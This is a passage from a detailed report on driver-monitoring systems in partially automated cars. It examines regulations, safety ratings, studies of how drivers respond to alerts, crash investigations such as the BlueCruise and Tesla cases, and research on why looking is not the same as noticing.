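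A warning at two seconds leaves the driver 2.5 seconds to react, and a warning at 3.5 seconds leaves one second. A warning at five seconds comes after the collision. Even the two-second warning would come too late for the driver to stop, although braking would make the impact less severe.

Earlier warnings would also be far more frequent. Suppose a driver looks away from the road 200 times in an hour, and 10 percent of these glances last longer than two seconds, 1 percent longer than 3.5 seconds and 0.1 percent longer than five. A two-second limit would give 20 warnings an hour, a 3.5-second limit two an hour, and a five-second limit one every five hours. Most of the 20 would interrupt glances that would have ended safely anyway, and drivers who get many of them may stop taking them seriously.

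Escalation eases this conflict because the car can respond mildly while the evidence is weak. A quiet chime after a harmless glance is only a minor annoyance. By the time the car starts to brake, the driver has ignored several warnings, so a false alarm is much less likely.

Frank Mütze of the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), which campaigns for safer roads, argues that five seconds is too long for a first warning and that regulators should have chosen two, or at most 3.5. He relies on a 2006 study of everyday driving, which found that glances of more than two seconds away from the road at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. That is good evidence that long glances are dangerous, but the best moment for a warning also depends on how many warnings drivers will tolerate and how quickly they respond. The study predates widespread Level 2 automation, which reduces the danger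 of a glance when it works and may lead drivers to look away more often.

### The European distraction warning

The European Union requires distraction warnings even in cars that cannot steer themselves. Regulation 2019/2144, its general law on vehicle safety, applies this requirement to new models from 7 July 2024 and to all new cars from 7 July 2026. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/...* (2023) set out the technical details. They became part of Delegated Regulation 2023/2590, which also applies from 7 July 2024.

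The system must switch itself on above 20 kilometres per hour and detect when the driver looks into a zone low in the cabin, below a plane that slopes down at 30 degrees from the driver's eyes. The zone excludes the windows, a margin of 10 degrees around them, and anything more than 55 degrees to either side. At 50 kilometres per hour or more, the car must warn a driver who looks into this zone for 3.5 seconds. Between 20 and 50 kilometres per hour, it may wait six seconds. Both limits can rise by 1.5 seconds in difficult conditions the manufacturer has declared in advance.

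Mütze objects that the longer limit applies where pedestrians and cyclists are most common. A driver who looks away for six seconds at 49 kilometres per hour travels 82 metres without watching the road.

The shape of the zone is a bigger weakness. A phone held 70 centimetres in front of the eyes and 30 centimetres below them is only 23 degrees down, so a car that met only the minimum requirements would never have to warn a driver who was reading it. At that distance, the phone would have to be more than 40 centimetres below the eyes to fall within the zone. Mütze considers such systems "virtually useless" because they need only detect gazes towards the lap or feet. That slightly overstates the limitation, since the tests also include the central screen and the instrument panel if these lie low enough.

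The tests also use conditions that are easy for the camera. They require only one driver, who by default wears no glasses, hat or mask and has no facial hair except eyebrows. Approval therefore does not show that the system works for drivers who wear glasses.

The annexes allow the system to use a camera but not to identify the driver. It may continuously record and keep only the data it needs to function, within a closed loop. Researchers studying how drivers respond to warnings over several months would have to collect the data another way. The driver must also be able to switch off the warnings, the whole system or both, depending on what the manufacturer offers. Whatever is switched off comes back on when the car next starts.

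Governments have since turned these requirements into UN Regulation No 183. UNECE's *Advanced Driver Distraction Warning (ADDW) systems* (2026) records 35 votes in favour and none against. Countries outside the European Union may therefore adopt the low zone too, unless they set a stricter one.

### Regulation 171 and hands-free driving

Regulation 171 is stricter about where the driver may look. The car must determine the direction of the driver's gaze, and may use head pose when the eyes are not visible or when head pose shows sooner that the driver has looked away. The manufacturer decides which areas are relevant to driving, but the dashboard and instrument panel do not count. Mütze credits ETSC with this exclusion. Because of it, a driver absorbed in the car's own touchscreen should also get a warning.

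The car must also monitor the driver's hands. If the driver lets go of the wheel, the car must issue a hands-on request after five seconds, or after ten if it can confirm that the driver is watching the road. A stronger request must follow within ten seconds, and a controlled stop within another ten. A driver who keeps watching the road without holding the wheel would therefore reach the stop within 30 seconds.

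Repeated short glances are harder to regulate. A driver counts as attentive again after looking back for a "sufficient" time, which must be at least 0.2 seconds. If 0.2 seconds were always enough, a driver could look at a phone for 4.9 seconds, glance up and start again without ever getting a warning. Manufacturers must therefore have a strategy for repeated glances, such as requiring a longer look at the road, but the regulation sets no limit on total time spent looking away. AttenD's two-second buffer would run out during the first 4.9-second glance.

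The regulation counts a driver as disengaged if they cannot safely perceive, plan or make decisions, but the specific tests the car must run concern the driver's hands, eyes and head. UNECE acknowledges in the introduction that current systems cannot directly assess whether the driver's mind is on the road. Manufacturers must add another check, such as one for drowsiness, for long periods without any driver input.

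Later amendments rely more on monitoring the driver's eyes. The first set, the 01 series, lets some cars start manoeuvres on their own and omit requests for hands on the wheel (UNECE, 2024). The 02 series adds manoeuvres that the car starts on roads other than motorways or while the driver's hands are off the wheel, and it strengthens the rules on monitoring. UN delegates adopted it in June 2026 (UNECE, 2026). Countries then have six months to block such a change (European Commission, 2025), so the 02 series cannot enter into force before the end of December 2026.

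Some delegations had doubts about the amendments. According to session reports reproduced in UNECE's *UN R171* (2026), China's representative asked for evidence that the earlier versions were safe enough. The chair of the task force replied that each new series was meant to cover more uses, not to correct safety problems. Another official said the committee would welcome safety data from all delegations. Norway's representative welcomed the better monitoring but warned that hands-free driving and manoeuvres started by the car might bring assistance too close to automated driving.

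ETSC raised a related objection in *UN endorsement of new assisted driving rules* (2026). The main safeguard for hands-free driving is a check that the driver is looking ahead, but a driver can look ahead while thinking about something else. Hand contact is weak evidence of attention too, but a driver whose hands are already on the wheel can correct the steering sooner.

### Available to take over

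At Level 3, the driver may stop watching the road. UN Regulation No 157, on automated lane keeping, instead requires the car to check that the driver is in the seat, wearing a seat belt and available to take over.

The car must treat the driver as unavailable unless at least two separate signs have shown in the last 30 seconds that the driver is available. Examples include blinking, a deliberate movement of the head or body, and use of a control that only the driver can reach. A driver who has fallen asleep should fail this test, but one who is watching a film passes because they still blink and move. They would fail a test that required their eyes to be on the road. If the car can no longer confirm that the driver is available, it must warn them immediately and, if they do not react within 15 seconds, ask them to take over.

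The car also issues this request to take over, called a transition demand, when it is about to reach the limits of what it can handle. The request must become more intense within four seconds. The car has to keep driving in the meantime, and if the driver has not responded, it may begin an emergency stop no earlier than ten seconds after the request. The direction of the driver's gaze matters only at the handover, when the car checks that the driver is attending to the road before it gives up the steering.

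Availability is a much weaker condition than awareness. A driver who has been reading for 20 minutes may be wide awake but not know that there is a motorcycle alongside. The ten seconds are meant to give the driver time to find out. UN delegates also adopted a broader regulation on automated driving in June 2026. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international motoring federation, asks regulators to define the role of the "fallback user" clearly and not to underestimate the demands on people who supervise these systems.

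### What the safety ratings reward

Carmakers can sell cars that do badly in consumer ratings, but the ratings often go further than the law. The IIHS protocol for Level 2 systems gives demerits in seven categories. The overall rating is good for a total of up to 9, acceptable for 10 to 29, marginal for 30 to 49, and poor for 50 or more.

| Category | What a car needs for a good rating | Demerits if poor |
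|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Detects the eyes, head and hands leaving the driving task and warns within 15 seconds | 30 |
| Attention reminders | Gives two kinds of alert within 10 seconds, then a third kind or a slowdown within 20 | 30 |
| Emergency escalation | Slows down within 35 seconds, calls for help and locks the driver out | 30 |
| Automated lane change | Changes lanes only if the driver starts or confirms it | 5 |
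| Restarting in traffic | Stays put after a two-minute stop, or if the driver is not looking at the road | 5 |
| Shared steering | Keeps lane centring on while the driver steers within the lane | 10 |
| Safety features | Requires a seat belt, emergency braking and lane departure protection | 50 |

In the escalation test, the tester looks down at the centre of the steering wheel and holds a foam block in both hands. A safety monitor in the passenger seat watches the traffic. The tester continues until the car has slowed by 16 kilometres per hour, the lane centring has switched off, or 35 seconds have passed without a slowdown. IIHS repeats the test three times and uses the worst result.

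The three kinds of alert are typically visual, audible and physical, such as a tug on the seat belt or a pulse of the brakes. A car that waited as long as Regulation 171 allows would still meet the IIHS timing for good attention reminders, since it would give two kinds of alert at five seconds and start to stop at 18 seconds. IIHS is stricter about the lockout, which must follow the first emergency slowdown and last until the driver restarts the car. The car must keep steering until the driver has taken over, so the lockout cannot leave an unresponsive driver without help.

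Under these weights, a car that changes lanes on its own gets only five demerits and can still receive a good overall rating, which is odd because IIHS holds that a driver should initiate or confirm every automated lane change. But a car with no driver monitoring gets a poor rating however well it does on the other criteria.

A more basic limit is that the tester follows a script, so IIHS can show that an alert comes on time, but not that it brings a distracted driver's attention back to the road. IIHS relies on the manufacturer to confirm how the emergency call and the lockout work.

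Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, also scores driver monitoring. Since 2023, it has defined a single glance away from the road of at least three seconds as a long distraction. It also counts a driver as distracted when short glances away add up to ten seconds within 30. Under the second rule, the driver in the earlier example, who alternated between 1.2 seconds on a phone and 1.3 seconds on the road, would count as distracted after about 20 seconds, although AttenD's buffer would never have run out. The 2026 protocol gives driver monitoring more weight and rewards cars that detect signs of impairment by alcohol or drugs.

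### The position in the United States

No federal safety standard in the United States requires cars to monitor the driver's attention, even cars with Level 2 automation. In 2021, Congress gave NHTSA until November 2024 to require technology that detects impaired drivers. The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 but missed the deadline. The rule would be aimed mainly at drunk driving, so it might not address sober drivers who are distracted by their phones.

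American manufacturers must report crashes involving these systems to NHTSA, which can investigate them and order recalls. The 2023 recall of Tesla's Autopilot followed such an investigation. ETSC sees this as an advantage over the European Union, which has no central agency that does this. The American approach, however, gives manufacturers no common threshold to design for.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes but cannot make rules, has called for a driver monitoring requirement. After the fatal Autopilot crash of 2016, it urged manufacturers to find better ways to sense whether drivers were engaged. In 2018, a Tesla on Autopilot steered into a barrier at a motorway exit in Mountain View, California, while its driver was probably playing a game on his phone. In its 2020 report on that crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA develop performance standards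 for driver monitoring with SAE International, and then require all new cars with Level 2 automation to meet them. NHTSA has not introduced such a requirement.

### The Dutch approval of Tesla's system

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) steers, brakes and changes lanes on city streets and motorways, but the driver must supervise it throughout. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved it under Regulation 171 in April 2026. Popa (2026), in *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*, reports that the assessment took 18 months and covered more than 400 requirements and 1.6 million kilometres of driving in Europe. Dutch drivers must complete a tutorial and pass a quiz before switching the system on.

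By 12 September 2026, Lithuania, Estonia, Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had accepted the Dutch certificate under the European Union's rules on mutual recognition, without carrying out their own tests. The Dutch authority therefore decided which monitoring was good enough for six countries.

The distance driven is too short to reveal much about fatal crashes. Western Europe has very roughly one road death for every 200 million kilometres driven, so 1.6 million kilometres of ordinary driving would be expected to produce less than 0.01 deaths. Test drives can reveal frequent errors and show whether warnings come on time, but they do not measure how well ordinary owners supervise the system after a year. A quiz does not measure this either, because it tests owners' knowledge of the rules rather than their attention on a long drive.

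Outsiders cannot check how RDW weighed these matters, because the assessment has been confidential at Tesla's request since 2024. The secrecy matters more because Regulation 171 leaves several decisions to the manufacturer. Tesla had to specify which areas count as relevant to driving and how the car deals with repeated glances, and to show RDW that it had guarded against foreseeable misuse.

Popa reports that some owners in the United States have fooled the cabin camera with sunglasses, dolls' heads and photographs of themselves. Raja Krishnamoorthi, a member of Congress, asked the transportation secretary to explain by 30 September whether the camera still works when a driver wears sunglasses or covers the lens. He also objected to a message that encourages drivers to "stay focused with FSD" when the car detects that they are drowsy. Handing more of the driving to the car may give a sleepy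 driver even less reason to stay awake.

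## What driver monitoring has achieved on the road

A driver monitoring system's alerts may get drivers to look up or touch the wheel without affecting what they do between alerts. A system may also make drivers more attentive but prevent too few crashes to measure. There is good evidence that drivers respond to alerts. The evidence on their attention the rest of the time is weaker and mostly discouraging, and there is almost no evidence on crashes.

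### How drivers respond to alerts

The most detailed study of drivers' responses followed 14 people new to partial automation as they drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. IIHS ran the study with the AgeLab, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and summarised it in *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024).

At that time, Tesla's Autopilot monitored drivers only through the torque sensor in the steering. When it detected no hands on the wheel for a short time, it showed an icon, a flashing blue light and a written message. The driver could clear the reminder by turning the wheel slightly or using certain controls. If the driver did nothing, the alerts escalated, and eventually the car stopped and disabled Autopilot for the rest of the trip.

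The volunteers drove a little over 12,000 miles (19,300 kilometres) with Autopilot on and received 3,858 warnings, about one every five kilometres, or one every three minutes at motorway speed. They took about three seconds on average to respond, usually by nudging the wheel. Only 72 of the warnings, about 2 percent, escalated because the driver responded too slowly. Sixteen of those escalations ended in a lockout, the strongest penalty available. One driver accounted for 12 of the lockouts, so the penalty did not deter that person.

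About half of the warnings were false alarms, given while the driver had at least one hand on the wheel but was moving it too little for the sensor to detect.

Drivers' behaviour also changed over the month. Between the first week and the fourth, initial reminders per mile rose 26 percent, while the rate of escalations fell 64 percent. After the first week, the average reminder was about half a second shorter.

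### What drivers do between alerts

Drivers who clear alerts faster may have learned to pay attention, or they may have learned to do only the minimum needed to silence them. The rise in reminders fits the second explanation better, because more attentive drivers should set off fewer reminders.

The researchers also recorded what drivers did during the alerts and in the ten seconds before and after. As the month went on, drivers more often did something besides driving, looked away from the road or had both hands off the wheel during these periods. They took their hands off again sooner after an alert stopped. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, concluded that escalating alerts are very effective at changing behaviour, but that cars need better safeguards to ensure the change makes drivers more attentive.

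This is fairly good but incomplete evidence that the drivers had learned to satisfy the sensor. The reminders alone prove little, because an attentive driver with a light grip would also learn to nudge the wheel quickly. The observations of gaze and hands are more convincing, but they cover only the periods around alerts. With 14 drivers, one person's habits can noticeably change the totals. It is also unclear how much the change in behaviour affected safety, since the drivers' lapses around each alert may have become shorter as well as more frequent.

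The fatal Autopilot crash of 2016 is an extreme example of how little the wheel sensor required of drivers. Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of that trip and detected torque from the driver's hands for a total of 25 seconds, according to NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026).

IIHS and the AgeLab also studied 29 volunteers who each drove a 2017 Volvo S90 for four weeks. Its Pilot Assist system required them to keep their hands on the wheel. The researchers compared how often the volunteers ate, groomed themselves or used electronic devices while driving on highways with the automation on and off. Volvo changed the software twice during the three years of data collection, so the researchers divided the drivers into three groups.

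| Group | Software | Distraction with the automation on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original version | More than without it, and more in the second half of the month |
| 2 | Improved lane centring | More than without it, and more in the second half of the month |
| 3 | Improved lane centring and attention reminders | More than without it, and about equal in both halves, at over 30 percent of the time |

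The new reminders may have stopped the rise in the third group, but Ian Reagan, who led the study, said the researchers could not be sure that the software caused the differences. The researchers had also started to recruit only people who drove a lot on highways, and drivers in this group were distracted from the start, which left less room for their behaviour to get worse.

The Volvo study shows that drivers did more things unrelated to driving when the car steered, even though it monitored their hands. However, drivers choose when to switch automation on, and they may choose easy stretches of road where they would have been less attentive anyway. Neither study had a comparison group using the same automation without monitoring. Drivers might have been even less attentive without the alerts.

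Drivers' beliefs about the car probably matter too. NTSB cites an IIHS survey in which 12 to 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partial automation as self-driving. It also cites research in which a carmaker's later systems, which steered for longer without interruption, led to more distraction than its earlier ones. The research also found that drivers were more engaged when they shared the steering with the car.

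### The first safeguard ratings

The Volvo and the Tesla in these studies monitored only the driver's hands, so the studies cannot show what a better monitor would achieve. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (March 2024) rates the safeguards of 14 systems from nine carmakers, using the protocol with the foam block and the covered camera. None earned a good rating. Teammate on the Lexus LS was rated acceptable, systems on the GMC Sierra and the Nissan Ariya were rated marginal, and the other 11 were rated poor.

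| Category | Systems that met every requirement | A failure in this category |
|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | 0 of 14 | The Mercedes-Benz had no camera facing the driver |
| Attention reminders | 4 of 14 | Seven systems gave no two-part alert within 15 seconds |
| Emergency procedures | 1 of 14 | Three systems took no emergency action at all |
| Safety features | 3 of 14 | Volvo's system kept running after the driver turned off lane departure prevention |

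The cars differed widely. When the tester looked away and held the foam block, one of the Lexus's two systems gave audible and visual alerts after four seconds and began to slow the car after 16. The other took no emergency action however long the tester ignored its warnings. Ford's two systems met every requirement for attention reminders and came very close to meeting those for driver monitoring, but they did not detect when the driver's hands were busy. The Ford Mustang Mach-E still received a poor overall rating.

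These ratings show how weak many safeguards were in early 2024, and some have changed since. The two Tesla systems, for example, were running software from before the December 2023 recall. IIHS expected carmakers to fix some of the faults through software updates.

### What Subaru owners report

Drivers can benefit from a monitor only if they leave it on. Subaru's DriverFocus works without any automation, and owners can turn it off in their settings. In the September 2024 survey of 3,475 owners by Cox and colleagues, 87 percent said they had it on for most or all of their drives, and 4 percent had turned it off under their profile. Those who had turned it off mainly cited annoyance and too many alerts.

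Among those who used the system, 97 percent had received at least one distraction alert in the previous 30 days, and 37 percent had received a drowsiness alert. About 64 percent agreed that it made them a safer driver, and 63 percent agreed that it helped them avoid distraction. Seventy percent of owners would want it again.

The survey is evidence that many drivers tolerate a camera, but it is weak evidence that the camera works. Nobody observed these drivers. Few of the invited owners responded, and those who did may like the system more than the rest. They also reported few missed detections, but drivers absorbed in their phones have no reason to notice that an alert is missing.

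IIHS's *Subaru owners see value in driver attention system* (2025) adds that many owners reported false alarms during lane changes, most likely because they had looked sideways without using the turn signal. IIHS proposes starting with an unobtrusive vibration and adding sound only after repeated signs of distraction or clear danger. Its research on lane departure warnings found that vibration annoyed drivers less than sound did. Vibration might make drivers less likely to switch the system off, but the survey did not test whether it would also make them more attentive.

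### Insurance claims and police records

The best data on crashes come from two studies of older cars by IIHS and its affiliate, the Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), both reported in IIHS (2024). In 2021 HLDI compared insurance claims for cars of the same make with different equipment. Claims for damage to other vehicles were 8 percent lower for 2017 to 2019 Nissan Rogues with forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking. Adding adaptive cruise control, or Nissan's partial automation on top of it, did not lower them further.

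In BMW and Mini cars from 2013 to 2017, the warning and braking systems were associated with a 13 percent reduction in the same kind of claim, or 25 percent in cars that also had adaptive cruise control. Partial automation again brought no statistically significant further reduction. But insurers' records cover every kind of road, so minor low-speed accidents can hide a benefit on motorways.

Jessica Cicchino of IIHS therefore studied police-reported crashes of the same models in 17 states from 2013 to 2022, including only the kinds that partial automation might prevent. The results for Nissan initially looked promising. Rogues with the warning and braking systems had 49 percent fewer front-to-rear crashes than Rogues without crash avoidance features. The reduction was 54 percent with adaptive cruise control and 62 percent with partial automation.

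Cicchino found that this extra reduction was the same on slow roads as on fast ones. If the automation had caused the reduction, it should have been larger on fast roads, where drivers use the feature most. The differences were greatest in the dark, and the Rogues with partial automation were more likely to have better headlights, which probably explain at least part of the apparent benefit. For the BMWs, she could examine only lane departure crashes, and found no significant effect.

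These results count against the claim that partial automation makes driving safer, but they reveal little about driver monitoring. The records do not show whether the automation was on, and the researchers did not compare kinds of monitoring. Automation with a poor monitor might increase crashes, and a good monitor might offset that increase. A study of automation and monitoring together would then find no effect. The cars were also five to 11 years old at the time, so newer systems may perform better.

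To isolate monitoring, researchers would have to compare cars with the same automation and different monitors, and count crashes per kilometre with the automation on. Suppose, for illustration, that the older monitor allows one relevant crash per million kilometres and the new one prevents a fifth of them. For an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group would have to drive about

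(1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 0.8) ÷ (1 − 0.8)² ≈ 353 million kilometres.

Large fleets can cover this distance, but someone has to record which system was on and whether the car crashed. American rules do not ensure that anyone does. Ford learned of one fatal crash involving its hands-free system two weeks later, from the driver's post on an online forum, and of another a month later, when NTSB investigators contacted it. According to the NTSB, NHTSA planned to propose that crash recorders capture more data on partial automation but dropped the plan in 2025.

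### The Tesla recall and its aftermath

Tesla's recall was the largest attempt by an American regulator to get a carmaker to improve its driver monitoring. NHTSA opened an investigation into Autopilot in 2021 and concluded that foreseeable misuse had apparently played a role in at least 13 fatal crashes. It also concluded that Tesla's methods of keeping drivers engaged were too weak for a system that drivers could use so freely.

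In December 2023, while the investigation was still open, Tesla recalled about 2 million vehicles, nearly all of its cars on American roads. The remedy was a software update that added more prominent alerts and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 and immediately opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Cars with the updated software had continued to crash, and drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could easily reverse it. Some crashes would have continued even if the update had prevented half of them, so the new crashes do not prove that it failed. Making part of the remedy optional and reversible is a clearer weakness, since the drivers most likely to misuse the feature may also be the most likely to undo the change.

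Tesla had meanwhile begun using the cabin camera, and Popa reports that Tesla's cars now track the driver's eyes and head as well as steering input. This should reduce one problem from the AgeLab study, because a camera can recognise an attentive driver whose hands are still. The camera also allows Tesla to warn drivers less often.

In December 2025 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, wrote on X that a new version of Full Self-Driving would let drivers text, depending on surrounding traffic. SlashGear's *'Full Self-Driving' Tesla Owners Can't Stop Falling Asleep At The Wheel* reports his later claim that version 14.3.3 "nags" drivers less. Fewer alerts are an improvement if Tesla has removed false ones, but not if it has allowed longer lapses, and it is unclear from Musk's statements which it has done.

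In 2026, NBC News collected 43 videos that appear to show people asleep at the wheel of moving Teslas, 17 of them from that year. Popa describes the drivers as asleep or otherwise distracted and says California police had issued 13 citations. One owner told NBC that he sleeps while the system is running.

Videos of drivers asleep with the automation on are strong evidence that the monitoring can fail, because a working system should not let a sleeping driver continue for long. Some owners also deliberately defeat the sensors. But the videos do not show how often either happens. People tend to post striking videos, most drivers who fall asleep are not filmed, and a few people may stage a video for attention. The number posted can also rise because more people use the feature. To estimate how common sleeping is, researchers would need cabin recordings from a random sample of drives and the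 total time the automation was on.

On 9 September 2026, Raja Krishnamoorthi cited the videos in his letter to Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy. The letter contained five questions, according to Electrek's *Congressman presses DOT on Tesla FSD after 43 sleeping-driver videos*, which also quotes Tesla as saying that its systems "require active driver supervision". Tesla, the department and NHTSA did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to its report in Claims Journal, *House Democrat Urges US Action Over Sleeping Tesla Drivers* (2026).

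NHTSA already had two investigations into Full Self-Driving open. They concern the car's driving more than the driver's attention, but that attention matters more if the car makes more errors than Tesla expects. One investigation covers 2.9 million vehicles and began in October 2025, after more than 50 reports of traffic violations and a series of crashes. The other covers 3.2 million vehicles and concerns whether the system can detect problems or warn drivers in poor visibility.

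### The BlueCruise crashes

Two crashes in 2024 left unusually detailed records of what a camera-based driver monitor registered. In both, a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E hit a stationary vehicle at night while using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. The NTSB published its report on the crashes on 31 March 2026.

| | San Antonio, 24 February 2024 | Philadelphia, 3 March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
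| Speed at impact | 120 km/h, where the limit was 113 | 117 km/h, where the limit was 72 |
| People killed | One | Two |
| Last distraction alert | 8 seconds before impact | 26 seconds before impact |
| Recorded gaze in the last 5 seconds | Alternated between the central screen and the windscreen | On the windscreen throughout |
| System's classification of the driver | Attentive, with medium to high confidence | Attentive, with high confidence |
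| Likely distraction | Navigation | Phone |
| Braking or evasive steering | None | None |

BlueCruise used a camera on the steering column and warned the driver if they looked away from the road for five seconds. If the driver continued to look away, the system gave stronger warnings and finally braked. Looking at the road for at least 0.2 seconds reset the five-second timer.

In San Antonio, the driver was following directions to a charging station. He spent four of the last five seconds before the crash looking at the central screen, in glances of 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. After each one he looked at the road, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds, and each look at the road reset the monitoring system's timer. At the scene he told police, "I saw a black thing, and that's about all." He later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road.

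The system had given him two alerts, 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Neither progressed to a stronger warning, so he apparently looked up both times, and a study that measured only responses to alerts would count both as successes. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. That period must have been slightly longer than 30 seconds, because the first alert came after he had looked away for at least five seconds, so that glance began at least 34 seconds before the crash.

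AttenD, with its two-second buffer, would have responded differently. Even if the buffer had been full five seconds before the crash, the first glance at the screen would have drained it to 0.6 seconds. The brief look at the road would have refilled it to 0.9, assuming that it refills as fast as it drains, and the second glance would have emptied it 2.3 seconds before the impact. The car was then about 77 metres from the stopped vehicle, too close to stop in time, but an alert driver might have braked hard or steered around it. Just before the crash, the driver of a car ahead of the Ford had changed lanes to avoid the same vehicle.

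The IIHS ratings could not have exposed this weakness. BlueCruise did well on attention reminders because the IIHS tester looks away continuously, while the driver in San Antonio kept glancing back at the road. Euro NCAP tests repeated glances and requires a two-second look at the road to restart the timer. None of the San Antonio driver's last three looks at the road lasted longer than 0.4 seconds.

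The Philadelphia crash revealed a different problem, which is that the system can mistake looking at a phone for looking at the road. Two seconds before the impact, the cabin camera photographed the driver facing forward with her eyes open and a dark object in her left hand, near the top of the steering wheel. The NTSB considered it likely that she was using a phone. Investigators put another driver in the same position in a similar car and asked him to look at a phone held in his line of sight to the road. The system consistently recorded that he was looking at the windscreen.

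The software had estimated the direction of his gaze correctly, but direction does not show how far away a person is looking. A line from the eyes can pass through a phone on its way to the windscreen, and the camera, which faced the driver from below, could not see the phone. The car would have to detect the phone itself, or signs that the driver was reading, because more accurate gaze estimates would not solve this problem.

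The driver was also impaired by alcohol, and cannabis may have worsened the impairment. Ford had not designed the monitor to detect impairment or drowsiness. She was driving 43 km/h over the limit in a work zone. Because the crash had several causes, nobody can say whether a better distraction monitor would have prevented it.

In both crashes, the car also failed to detect the hazard. Above 65 miles per hour (105 km/h), Ford's cruise control does not brake for vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving. Ford chose this limit because the sensors can mistake signs and bridges for stopped cars, which could cause dangerous sudden braking. The owner's manual did not mention this specific limit. Automatic emergency braking was on in both cars but did not activate, and Ford told investigators it would not expect such systems to respond reliably under these conditions. The driver was therefore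 the main safeguard against a type of failure Ford already knew about. An Uber test vehicle's fatal collision with a pedestrian in 2018 also involved both an automation failure and an inattentive operator.

The NTSB considers Ford's use of both a camera and a wheel sensor better than relying on the wheel sensor alone. It recommends that NHTSA require all new cars capable of Level 2 automation to have a monitor that warns about accumulated short glances away from the road, distinguishes looking at the road from looking at an object between the driver and the road, and times its alerts to minimize how long the driver looks away. It asks Ford to make the same changes in its new vehicles.

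NTSB also recommended that Ford keep automatic emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is running and restrict how far drivers can exceed the speed limit. It wants new Level 2 cars to record alerts and system faults and to notify the manufacturer of serious crashes, which would provide some of the data needed to evaluate monitoring. In a statement reported by Shepardson for Reuters, Ford pointed out that one of the two Ford drivers was impaired by alcohol and said it would seriously consider the recommendations.

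According to NHTSA, SAE International showed little interest in developing the driver monitoring standards that NTSB had recommended in 2020. In July 2025, NHTSA told NTSB investigators that it had enough expertise to write the standards alone, and in November it presented the first results of its research.

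## Why looking is not the same as noticing

Shortly before each of the BlueCruise crashes, Ford's system classified the driver as attentive. But even a perfect measurement of gaze would show only where the driver's eyes were pointing. To conclude that the driver is supervising the car safely, a designer has to assume that a driver who looks at the road attends to it, that a driver who attends to it understands what is happening, and that a driver who understands will act in time. The chance that a driver looking at a hazard responds to it is therefore a product:

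P(act | look) = P(attend | look) × P(understand | attend) × P(act | understand)

If each of these held nine times out of ten, the driver would respond in only 73 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9).

Researchers who study eye movements often assume that people process whatever their eyes have settled on with no appreciable lag. *Visual scan patterns reflect to human computer interactions* (2019) traces this "eye-mind assumption" to the psychologists Just and Carpenter, who proposed it in the 1970s. It is plausible for someone solving a puzzle, who needs each thing they look at. A driver whose car is steering itself well has no immediate use for what they see, so their mind is freer to wander.

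### From gaze to attention

Airline pilots' minds also wander while they supervise automation. In *Vigilance impossible*, Casner and Schooler (2015) studied why pilots miss things they are supposed to monitor and found that pilots sometimes think about something other than what they are looking at. Mumaw and Billman (2023), in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, give an upcoming holiday and a family situation as examples of such thoughts. An eye tracker would still record these pilots as looking at their instruments.

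Casner and Schooler also found that pilots may have some control over their daydreaming, and may suppress it when they expect a short period in which monitoring matters. This control is less useful to the driver of a Level 2 car, because the car can make an error at any moment without warning.

Interrupting people has mixed effects. A telephone call improved the performance of Mackworth's observers, but Schooler told UC Santa Barbara (2015) that interruptions contributed to the pilots' lapses as well as breaking up the monotony. The university's article *Mission Impossible?* concludes that people may be inherently bad at watching computers work, and that careful selection and training are unlikely to change this. One study of pilots cannot support so broad a conclusion, especially as the pilots seemed able to choose when to daydream.

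*Thoughts in Flight* recounts older experiments in which pilots using a high level of automation could not answer basic questions about their situation or, in one case, did not know where they were. It offers two possible explanations. The pilots' minds may have wandered, or they may have been concentrating on something they heard about the flight. A pilot working out a complicated instruction from air traffic control can stare at a display without taking it in.

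People can also miss an object because they are concentrating on something else in the same place, which psychologists call inattentional blindness. In 1999 Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris asked people to follow part of the action in a video. Across the different versions of the experiment, almost half failed to notice something unexpected, such as a person in a gorilla suit walking through the scene. Mumaw and Billman suggest that something similar happened before the crash of Spanair flight 5022, when a visual check failed to reveal that the flaps were in the wrong position for take-off.

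Expectation influences what drivers notice, as it did for the viewers in the gorilla experiment. A driver who is watching the car ahead for brake lights may overlook a tyre lying in the lane. But the finding that half the viewers missed the gorilla doesn't give a rate for driving, because the viewers had a demanding task, whereas a driver supervising automation may have little to do. Simons and Chabris also did not track the viewers' eyes, so they could not show that each person who missed the gorilla had looked straight at it.

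In extreme cases, people may not notice a loud alarm either. Mumaw and Billman describe accidents, including Tatarstan flight 363, in which the pilot was probably disoriented and kept pushing the nose down. In some, an automatic voice repeated "terrain, terrain" for as long as ten seconds, and the pilot did not change course. Investigators cannot know what these pilots heard, but the cases are a reason for a car to start slowing down after a few unanswered warnings, because a louder one may not work.

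### From attention to understanding

The best-known evidence that people can look at an important indication and fail to act on it comes from an experiment that Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens published in 2007. Ten captains and ten first officers from two American airlines, who all flew only the Boeing 747-400, made a one-hour simulated flight from San Francisco to Los Angeles. The researchers planted several problems, including false indications of what the autopilot was doing, and recorded where the pilots looked. Afterwards, they tested how well the pilots understood the automation. Mumaw had described this design in a 2000 talk, *What's it doing now?*, when the analysis was just beginning.

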